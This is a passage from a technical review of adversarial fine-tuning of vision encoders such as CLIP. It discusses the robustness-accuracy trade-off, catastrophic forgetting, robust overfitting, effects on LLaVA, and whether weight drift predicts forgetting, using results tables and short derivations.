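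Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images is the control for forgetting. Suppose CLIP scores 70% on a held-out dataset, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, and 52% after adversarial fine-tuning on the same data. The total drop is 18 points, but ordinary fine-tuning also loses 6, so the attack accounts for the other 12.

To test for robust overfitting, the trainer sets aside some images, measures robust accuracy on them after every epoch and keeps the checkpoint that scores highest. If the drop in clean performance disappears at that checkpoint, the cause was training for too long.

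### The same-task loss without pretraining

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from random weights. Its clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, but adversarial training lowered it to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. The loss at 8/255 was 12.6 points, compared with 7.9 for Mądry and colleagues' network at the same budget. The pretrained ViT-Base lost 11 points, which is between these two figures, so forgetting is not needed to explain its loss. A stricter control would train the same ViT-Base from random weights, though transformers of that size learn poorly from so few images.

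Adding clean images to the training batches restores only part of the lost clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each batch clean, clean accuracy at 8/255 rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. With very few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the attacked images worked like extra training data. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

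### Why 99% clean accuracy can limit robust accuracy to 19%

Tsipras and colleagues then constructed a classification problem in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier can therefore be more accurate with the weak features than with the strong one.

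Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. This is enough to shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the average of the weak features then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and in the proof the attacker leaves it unchanged.

To derive the bound for any classifier, let u be its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is wrong. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

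$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v \le \delta$$

Consider an attacked example whose strong feature is right. Its strong feature points to the true class and its weak features point to the other one. It has exactly the same distribution as a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must treat the two alike, although their labels differ, so it is right on the attacked examples as often as it is wrong on the clean ones, at rate v. By the same argument, it is right at rate u on attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore

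$$p\,v + (1-p)\,u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\Big[(1-p)\,v + p\,u\Big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The first inequality holds because p ≥ 1/2, so p²/(1−p) ≥ 1−p. With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1−p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Counting examples gives the same answer. Among 1,000 clean examples, the strong feature is wrong on about 50. A classifier that makes only 10 errors must get at least 40 of those 50 right, so it must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when the two kinds of feature conflict. The attack creates such a conflict in 950 of the 1,000 examples. If the classifier still follows the weak features on 80% of them, it gets only 190 right.

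Ignoring the weak features gives 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution, while ordinary training gives more than 99% clean and less than 1% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for another simple model, in which a fixed loss remains with unlimited data except in a special case.

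### Whether real images force the trade-off

The classes in this example overlap, since a weak feature can take any value under either label. The attack is also as large as the distance between the class means. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) objected in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image datasets are very different. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, they found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, or 54 of the 255 levels, compared with a usual attack budget of 8 levels. After they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images from a subset of ImageNet, the smallest distance between classes was 0.180, and the budget was only 0.005.

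They proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are this far apart. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A CIFAR-10 image that an attacker has changed by 0.031 is within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so its classification doesn't change.

If such a classifier exists, the fault must lie in training, and Yang and colleagues pointed to poor generalization. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% under ordinary training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, recovered some of the loss. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4%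 to 62.4%. The best ordinarily trained network reached 96.7% clean accuracy.

The classifier in their proof depends on every image that a class could contain, but they could measure distances only between images in finite datasets. They partly acknowledge this gap. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) suggests that most real datasets look well separated only because they are small.

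Prach and Lampert (2024) give a stronger reply in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They accept that an accurate and robust classifier may exist, as human vision suggests, but prove that its existence does not make it learnable. In their construction, each example has d − 1 large features, each either +1 or −1, and a table assigns a label to every combination of them. There is also one tiny feature, whose sign always equals the label.

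Ordinary learning is trivial here, because the sign of the tiny feature gives the answer. A robust classifier also exists, since small changes cannot flip the large features and the table is always right. But an attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the table. If the table's entries are random, the learner cannot infer the unseen ones from those it has seen. With 50,000 training examples, the proof uses 23 features, so the table has about 4.2 million entries and the learner sees at most 1.2% of them. It can only guess the others, so its average robust accuracy stays below 51%.

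Real images are less extreme but have some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into components ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Removing the 512 components that vary most left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. These faint patterns help clean accuracy, but a small perturbation can overwrite them. Doubling the training data raised robust accuracy by about 5 points, but these networks had mathematically guaranteed robustness to a different kind of perturbation, so the gain may not carry over to PGD training.

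I think limited data is the most likely explanation, but others are possible. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that robust classification can require exponentially larger networks even when a straight line separates the classes.

 

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites a related view, that clean accuracy falls because the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust. On either account, the drop in clean accuracy on the same task depends on the data and the model.

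### Forgetting on tasks outside the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning causes forgetting even without attacks. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten datasets with six methods that update the whole image encoder. As the model trained on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in ten classes, its accuracy on EuroSAT rose, while its accuracy on the other datasets was almost always below its starting value. The only exception was a dataset of textures under one of the methods. Testing these models only on EuroSAT would miss this forgetting.

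The same problem affects before-and-after comparisons of adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models. Some of the accuracy TeCoA loses on other datasets, for example, might also be lost with ordinary training on ImageNet. Without ordinary training as a control, readers may blame the attack for losses caused by the narrow dataset.

The extra loss that remains after subtracting the control may not all be forgetting. A robust encoder has to rely less on faint patterns that help clean accuracy, so it may do worse on every dataset, however broad its training data. Estimating how much of the loss comes from this requires a robust model, such as ΔCLIP, trained on data about as varied as the original pretraining set. If that model also does worse than ordinary CLIP on a held-out task, the gap is better described as a trade-off than as forgetting.

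### Features that survive a broken text alignment

CLIP can lose zero-shot accuracy while its image features remain as useful as before, because the text embeddings stay fixed when only the image encoder changes. If fine-tuning rotated every image embedding in the same way, the distances between images would not change, but the embedding of a cat picture would no longer lie close to that of "A photo of a cat.", and zero-shot accuracy could fall to chance.

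Mukhoti and colleagues therefore measure forgetting with a linear probe. They freeze the image encoder, train a new linear classifier on labelled images from the held-out task, and compare its accuracy before and after fine-tuning:

$$\text{Feature forgetting} = A_{\mathrm{LP}}(\theta_0, D') - A_{\mathrm{LP}}(\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}, D')$$

(They use the opposite sign and apply the measure to ordinary fine-tuning.) In the rotation example this difference is zero, because the new classifier can rotate with the embeddings. Whether the model has forgotten anything then depends on how it is used. It has lost the ability to classify images by text prompts, but a classifier trained on its features works as well as before. Readers can tell these cases apart if a study reports both zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy.

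Research on language models has found similar reversible losses. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. Retraining on half of the old data brought accuracy back to nearly 100%, or to 96% if the model had finished training on the new task.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation similar to the rotation example. Training a model on new facts moved its internal representations of old facts all in a common direction. This hid the old facts but left their relative positions mostly intact, and subtracting the shared movement prevented the collapse. A slower drift of individual facts caused the lasting loss. Neither study used attacks or images, so they are a reason to run the linear probe on robust CLIP models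 but do not predict its result.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial fine-tuning changes the features as well as their alignment. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports that adversarially fine-tuned encoders respond much less to small random changes in clean images from 16 datasets. Robustness requires some of this insensitivity, and the measurement does not show how much useful detail the encoders lost with it.

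### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as its accuracy on attacked training images kept improving. Clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so anyone choosing between the two checkpoints by clean accuracy would have picked the less robust one.

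Overfitting sometimes lowers clean accuracy as well. Rice and colleagues also continued training a publicly released robust ImageNet model at 4/255. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% and clean accuracy from 63.0% to 49.5%, though the final clean figure varied by about 14 points from epoch to epoch. A loss like this on the fine-tuning task could easily be mistaken for forgetting or for the trade-off.

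Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which single-step training leaves a model vulnerable to PGD even on its training images. With robust overfitting, the model still resists PGD on those images but is less robust on new ones.

Early stopping is a simple and effective way to limit overfitting. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to choose the checkpoint and got 53.1% robust accuracy from a ResNet-18, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Penalties on large weights and heavier image distortions did no better than early stopping when used on their own. Larger networks were more robust but overfitted too. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published robust accuracy of TRADES, so comparing one method at its best epoch with another at its last can make a benefit of early stopping look like a benefit of the method.

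Wang, Ding and Wang's sparse method, which freezes some of the weights, reached 44.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD on ViT-Base, against 43.6% for full-parameter training. They attribute the difference to a reduction in robust overfitting. But their 40-epoch runs first cut the learning rate at epoch 35, which left little time for the decline in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues saw after such a cut. Comparing the best and final checkpoints of both runs would test the explanation directly.

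## How much CLIP loses when it is adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet

Full-parameter adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet can improve CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet while making it much less accurate on other datasets. Fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with TeCoA at a perturbation budget of 2/255 raised its ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 80.1%, but lowered its average clean accuracy on fourteen other datasets from 72.2% to 55.9%.

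### What TeCoA trains

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. PGD alters each ImageNet image to push its embedding away from the fixed text embedding of the correct class, and the trainer updates the image encoder to pull it back. For an attacked image z with label y, the loss is

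$$L(\phi, z, y) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

As before, φ and ψ are the image and text encoders, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between the cosines. Suppose there are only two classes, τ is 0.01, and an image has a cosine of 0.30 with the right class and 0.25 with the wrong one. The loss is then 0.007, and an attack that swaps the two cosines raises it to 5.007.

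Training can change every weight in the image encoder, but the loss refers only to ImageNet's class names. The embedding of an Audi photograph can move away from the text "Audi" without increasing the loss, as long as it stays close to "sports car". Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's worse performance on other datasets to this. They also note that cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change that length freely. This doesn't affect classification by text prompt, but it can disrupt a chat model that uses the raw vectors.

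Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small addition to the model's input instead of the model's weights. Prompt tuning gave more robustness than full fine-tuning when the loss did not use text, but less when the loss used text.

### The first TeCoA model and a better recipe

In the original experiments, TeCoA raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and fifteen other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues measured its effect on clean accuracy using the model Mao's team had released, a ViT-B/32 trained for ten epochs against a two-step attack with a perturbation limit of 1/255. They then trained their own version with the same limit for two epochs against a ten-step attack.

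| ViT-B/32 encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust at 1/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, robust at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 0.3 |
| TeCoA, original recipe | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 |
| TeCoA, revised recipe | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 |

Both recipes attack each image for 20 steps in total. At 2K + 3 units of computation per training step, the original recipe takes 70 units per image, while the revised one, which produced the better model, takes 46. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) later used the revised settings for its TeCoA baseline.

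The original recipe lowered ImageNet accuracy by 7.6 points, while the revised recipe raised it by 8.1, so poor settings explain all of the original loss on ImageNet. Changing the settings reduced the loss elsewhere only from 13.8 points to 11.0.

### Clean accuracy on fifteen datasets

Schlarmann's team trained a ViT-L/14, the size that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 because Mao's team had not trained one. Training ran for two epochs in batches of 128, or about 20,000 updates. Wang's team, which developed ΔCLIP, later tested TeCoA encoders of this size at both budgets on a wider set of datasets. The last column below gives the robust accuracy of the encoder trained at 4/255 under an attack of the same size. The original CLIP scores 0% under that attack.

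| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA at 2/255, clean | TeCoA at 4/255, clean | TeCoA at 4/255, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, same classes) | 69.8 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 30.6 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 70.8 | 32.5 | 19.8 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 87.8 | 80.1 | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 34.3 |
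| ObjectNet (objects at unusual angles) | 68.9 | 47.6 | 39.6 | 13.1 |
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 61.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 50.2 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 18.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.3 | 44.4 | 38.0 | 16.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.0 | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.6 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
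| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 12.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 55.2 |
| Average without ImageNet | 72.2 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 23.8 |

The losses at 2/255 range from 1 point on sketches to 38 on ImageNet-A, so any average depends heavily on which datasets are included. Schlarmann and colleagues measured a smaller average drop on their thirteen datasets, from 73.1% to 60.0% at 2/255 and to 54.2% at 4/255. Their datasets exclude ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and they include PCAM, a two-class set of medical images on which the original CLIP scored only 52.0%, already close to chance.

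On some datasets, the encoder trained at 4/255 gained little robustness despite a large loss of clean accuracy. On Stanford Cars, it lost 40 points of clean accuracy and reached 8.5% robust accuracy. On aircraft, it lost almost two thirds of its clean accuracy and reached 2.0% robust accuracy.

### Why the losses point to forgetting

At 2/255, clean accuracy rose by 4.6 points on ImageNet, the training task, but fell by an average of 16.3 points on the other datasets. We would expect this from forgetting, whereas a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy should lower clean accuracy on ImageNet too.

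The gain on ImageNet does not rule out a loss of accuracy from adversarial training, because the 75.5% baseline comes from a CLIP model that had never trained on ImageNet's labels, whereas TeCoA uses those labels in every update. Ordinary fine-tuning would also have raised ImageNet accuracy, probably by more. *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026) made this comparison with a ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes. TeCoA raised clean accuracy there from 57.3% to 64.0%, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 79.0%, 15 points higher than TeCoA.

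Comparing the two attack budgets helps to separate the causes of the loss, because the runs differ only in attack strength. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on ImageNet and by an average of 7.2 points on the other datasets. Most of this further loss could result from making the encoder more robust, since accuracy fell nearly as much on ImageNet as elsewhere. That doesn't explain the first 16 points lost on the other datasets, because the encoder's ImageNet accuracy rose over the same fine-tuning.

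On Stanford Cars, FARE, which trains on the same images as TeCoA but keeps embeddings close to the original CLIP's, retained 70.5% clean accuracy at the 2/255 budget. It was also slightly more robust than TeCoA to attacks of that size, with 26.0% accuracy against 22.2%. Most of TeCoA's 28-point loss in clean accuracy on cars was therefore avoidable without giving up robustness, even when training every weight of the encoder.

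The loss also depends on the kind of dataset. Stanford Cars labels cars by make, model and year, while ImageNet mostly sorts them into broad types such as minivan and sports car. Training only on the broad types does not require the encoder to preserve the finer distinctions. By contrast, the encoder lost only 2.6 points on Caltech-101, which contains common objects. This pattern is consistent with forgetting but is weak evidence alone, because fine distinctions also tend to depend on faint details that an attacker can overwrite.

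CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 70.8% to 32.5% after TeCoA fine-tuning. All 200 ImageNet-A classes belong to ImageNet, so TeCoA trained directly against their text embeddings. The missing class names that Schlarmann's team blame for the losses on other datasets therefore cannot explain this drop. ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet in its photographs, which were chosen because a standard ImageNet classifier got them wrong. CLIP had learned to handle many of them in pretraining, and it apparently lost much of that ability when it trained on more typical examples.

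Results on ImageNet-V2 give some support to Wang and colleagues' view that TeCoA overfits to ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 was collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible, yet TeCoA improved accuracy on it by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.6 on ImageNet. However, overfitting in the usual sense would have lowered the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which did not happen at 2/255, so the losses on the other datasets are better described as forgetting.

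These accuracies don't show whether CLIP lost useful features or only their alignment with text. Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far TeCoA moved the embeddings of unaltered ImageNet images. The average squared distance was 237 at 2/255 and 293 at 4/255, compared with 904 when a 4/255 attack was applied to the original encoder. TeCoA's shift is large, but a rotation that preserves the features could move the embeddings as far. A linear probe on Stanford Cars or ImageNet-A would be a better test of whether the features survived.

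### Captions, written text and missed objects in LLaVA

LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder. It passes the image encoder's vectors through a small connecting network into a language model, which then describes the image or answers questions about it. Wang and colleagues compared LLaVA's performance on unaltered images when it used the original ViT-L/14 encoder and when it used the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255.

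| Test | Original encoder | TeCoA at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.7 | 94.0 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 78.8 | 50.9 |
| VQAv2, general questions (accuracy, %) | 71.5 | 61.8 |
| TextVQA, questions about writing in the image (accuracy, %) | 37.0 | 19.5 |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100. The largest relative loss was on TextVQA, where accuracy fell by almost half. ImageNet rarely requires a model to read text, so fine-tuning on it does little to preserve that skill.

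The 17.5-point drop in the first comparison is the fairer estimate of the damage to reading. In a second comparison by the same team, TextVQA accuracy falls further, from 46.1% to 20.4%, but the original encoder is a version of CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, while TeCoA's takes 224 by 224. The larger images contain more than twice as many patches, which helps with small writing.

The same mismatch affects that team's results on POPE, a hallucination test in which the model must say whether a particular object is in an image. LLaVA's average score fell from 85.9 with the 336-pixel encoder to 75.0 with TeCoA. In this case Schlarmann and colleagues provide a baseline with the plain ViT-L/14, which scored 84.5. The TeCoA encoders scored 75.9 at 2/255 and 72.2 at 4/255, so the higher resolution does not account for the loss.

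POPE uses the F1 score, which drops both when a model reports objects that aren't there and when it misses objects that are, so "hallucination" is too narrow a description of these results. In one example from Schlarmann's team, many people are plainly visible, but LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder answers that there are none.

A larger language model did not compensate for the weaker encoder. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA instead of the 7-billion one, TextVQA accuracy still fell from 39.1% to 22.0% with the encoder fine-tuned at 4/255. OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, also got worse, and its average over two captioning and two question-answering tests fell from 53.0 to 41.9. Accuracy fell less on questions that depend more on reasoning, such as illustrated science questions, where LLaVA dropped from 64.5% to 59.9%.

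Some of this damage may be repairable. Schlarmann's team replaced the encoder but left the rest of each chat model unchanged, so the connecting network received embeddings unlike those it was trained on. They note that retraining this network could correct for changes in embedding length. Retraining it could not recover details that the encoder no longer represents.

### The missing control and newer encoders

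The ViT-L/14 results all come from one family of models and one fine-tuning dataset, and they include no control model fine-tuned without attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably have caused part of the 16-point loss, since Yu's team found that fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet without attacks also lowered zero-shot accuracy, though by less than TeCoA did.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of more than 8% in clean accuracy on unseen datasets for TeCoA and two later methods that also train against text. Before-and-after figures for newer encoders are scarce. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* also compares defences on CoCa, another model trained on image and caption pairs, but fine-tunes it on web captions instead of ImageNet, so both the encoder and the training data differ.

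The most informative recent measurement uses DINOv2, a Meta image encoder trained without captions. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) fine-tunes two DINOv2-based systems that recognise where a photograph was taken. It also includes a matching model trained without any attack as a control, which the CLIP tables lack. On Nordland, a dataset with large seasonal changes not covered by the training images, the control lost 6.5 points of clean performance. Plain adversarial training reduced clean performance by 34.9 points in one system and 41.0 in the other.

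Those last two figures come from the most robust checkpoints, chosen with no limit on the loss of clean performance. The paper's own method allowed checkpoints to lose at most 5 points on validation images. It lost only 1.6 and 2.5 points on Pitts30k, a set of city street views, but 17 to 24 points on Nordland and on SPED, which also has large changes in season and lighting. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore explains only a small part of the loss on Nordland, and the loss on a validation set that resembles the training data was a poor predictor of the rest.

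## Why adversarial fine-tuning moves a model further from its pretrained state

Adversarial fine-tuning changes a model's weights more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, and it also causes more forgetting. How much a model forgets depends less on the size of the weight change than on how the change affects the model's outputs, and therefore on the attack, the starting model and the training images. Researchers often attribute the extra forgetting to the larger weight change, but size alone is a poor predictor of what a model has lost.

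### How the argument began with language models

Dong and colleagues argued in 2021 that adversarial fine-tuning moves language models such as BERT further from their pretrained state because attacked inputs lie outside the range of the pretraining data. To classify these inputs correctly, training has to change the weights more or run for longer. These larger changes overwrite general features learned in pretraining, and the fine-tuning data is too narrow to restore them.

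Their measurements mostly concern how far the weights move. They trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones while an attacker replaced words with near-synonyms, and they tracked the relative distance between the current weights θ and the pretrained weights θ₀:

$$d(\theta) = \frac{\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2}{\|\theta_0\|_2}$$

The distance kept growing throughout adversarial fine-tuning, and was larger at the end when they raised β, the weight on robustness in a loss similar to TRADES. They add that adversarial fine-tuning often takes several times as many iterations as ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the weights more time to drift. They cite earlier work for the claim that attacked text lies outside the pretraining data, and did not measure this themselves.

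One comparison suggests that distance from the pretrained weights is not the main problem. Penalising that distance lowered BERT's robust accuracy on film reviews from 74.8% to 73.9% under one attack and raised it from 68.3% to 69.1% under another. A method that preserved information in the model's features, without limiting how far the weights moved, raised robust accuracy to 77.2% and 70.1% under the same two attacks.

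### Clean and attacked fine-tuning of CLIP

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to CLIP in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned every weight of a ViT-B/32 image encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, once on clean images and once with TeCoA at a budget of 1/255. The clean run serves as a control, which the ViT-L/14 results lack. Both runs moved the model away from its original weights, but the adversarial run moved it further.

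| Clean accuracy on | Original CLIP | Tuned on clean images | Tuned on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet (training task) | 56.0 | 58.6 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet | 62.0 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 66.8 |
| Food-101 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 52.8 |
| EuroSAT | 50.8 | 38.6 | 18.9 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 55.3 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 55.3 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| Average of 14 other datasets | 60.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |

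The average leaves out Tiny-ImageNet and PCAM. For PCAM, the published table repeats the attacked model's score on Stanford Cars, apparently by mistake.

Fine-tuning on clean images lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 6.2 points, and fine-tuning on attacked images lowered it by 14.4, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about two fifths of the loss. The remaining 8.2 points may not all be due to forgetting. The model fine-tuned on attacked images was also 9.8 points less accurate than the clean one on Tiny-ImageNet itself, so a general tradeoff between robustness and accuracy could explain much of the difference on the other datasets.

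Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to drift in the weights, and their method adds a loss term that keeps the model's outputs near the original's. However, the drift does not match the drops in accuracy on individual datasets. On Stanford Cars and SUN397, the adversarially fine-tuned model did no worse than the one fine-tuned on clean images, although its weights had moved further. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially fine-tuned model lost 23 points, while the clean one lost less than one.

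The control is also weak because ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by only 2.6 points, while Yu's team gained almost 22 points with the same model size and dataset. A clean run that learned the task as well as theirs might also have drifted further and forgotten more.

Training on attacked images can badly reduce performance on other tasks without changing any pretrained weights, so weight distance alone can miss the damage. In a separate test in the same paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used TeCoA to train visual prompts instead of CLIP's weights. Average clean accuracy on the same 14 datasets fell to 25.2%, even though the weight distance was zero. Removing the prompts would restore the original model, so this is not forgetting in the usual sense.

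### Why attacked images change the weights more

An image attacked with a budget of 1/255 has nearly the same pixels as the original, but the model responds to it very differently. The original CLIP classified 56.0% of clean Tiny-ImageNet images correctly and only 0.4% under a ten-step attack of this size.

These wrong predictions lead to larger updates. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score s of class k is

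$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where p is the probability the model gives the class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the earlier two-class example for TeCoA, the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.3% on the clean image, so the gradient for each score has size 0.007. The attack swaps the two cosines and leaves the correct class with 0.7%, which raises the gradient to 0.993, almost 150 times as large.

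Wang, Zhang and colleagues used SGD, where each weight update is proportional to the gradient, so attacked images produce much larger steps at the start. This explanation doesn't directly apply to the work of Dong's team, who used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and so removes most of the effect of gradient size. With AdamW, the extra distance has to come from gradients that keep pointing in the same direction, or from a longer run.

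Gradients also shrink more slowly in adversarial training than in ordinary fine-tuning, so they keep moving the weights for longer. Ordinary fine-tuning gradually runs out of training images that the model gets wrong, whereas adversarial training searches for new errors after every update.

### Whether weight distance predicts forgetting

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ. The effect on the loss for an old task is approximately

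$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0 + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \approx g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

Here g is the gradient of the old task's loss at the pretrained weights, and H describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) applies the first term to language models. An update on new examples harms an old example most when their gradients point in opposite directions. If the gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero however large the update is.

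After thorough pretraining, g may be close to zero, and the curvature then determines how much the update raises the old loss. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the first direction raises the old loss by 0.5. Moving them by 1 in the second, ten times as far, raises it by only 0.005, a hundredth as much.

Real models partly show this pattern. *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) ranked a translation model's weights by their importance for general text, then trained the model further on a specialised subject. The most important weights changed more than the others, and the paper attributes the forgetting to these larger changes.

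Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the predictors in *RL's Razor*. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone in many ways, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They calculated how much of the variation in forgetting each predictor explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Change between the original and fine-tuned network | R² |
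|---|---|
| Output probabilities on the new task (KL divergence from the original) | 0.96 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, by three measures of distance | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Weight distance was therefore informative but far from decisive. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes.

The fine-tuning task was to decide whether a digit was odd or even, and the network could answer with any digit with the correct parity. The images could therefore be labeled correctly in many ways, and the researchers chose the labeling closest to the network's original outputs. Training on those labels caused the least forgetting of any method they tried.

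This result suggests why adversarial fine-tuning is risky. The original CLIP misclassifies nearly every attacked image, so no training method can make it robust without greatly changing its outputs on those images. Its outputs on clean images could stay much the same, which FARE aims for but TeCoA's loss does not require.

The relationship may not hold everywhere. Shenfeld and colleagues found a weaker fit in larger language models, with an R² of 0.71. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between output change and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each of its correlations is based on only six models. Neither study involved attacks, so it is still unclear which predictor is better for robust CLIP models.

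Evidence from CLIP itself comes from fine-tuning on clean images. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT, its linear-probe accuracy on eight other datasets fell by an average of 5.7 points. A penalty on weight distance reduced the drop to 2.6 points, so staying close to the original weights helped. But weight distance did not predict which method would better preserve accuracy, because a penalty on changes to the model's features let the weights move further and accuracy on the other datasets rose by 0.9 points.

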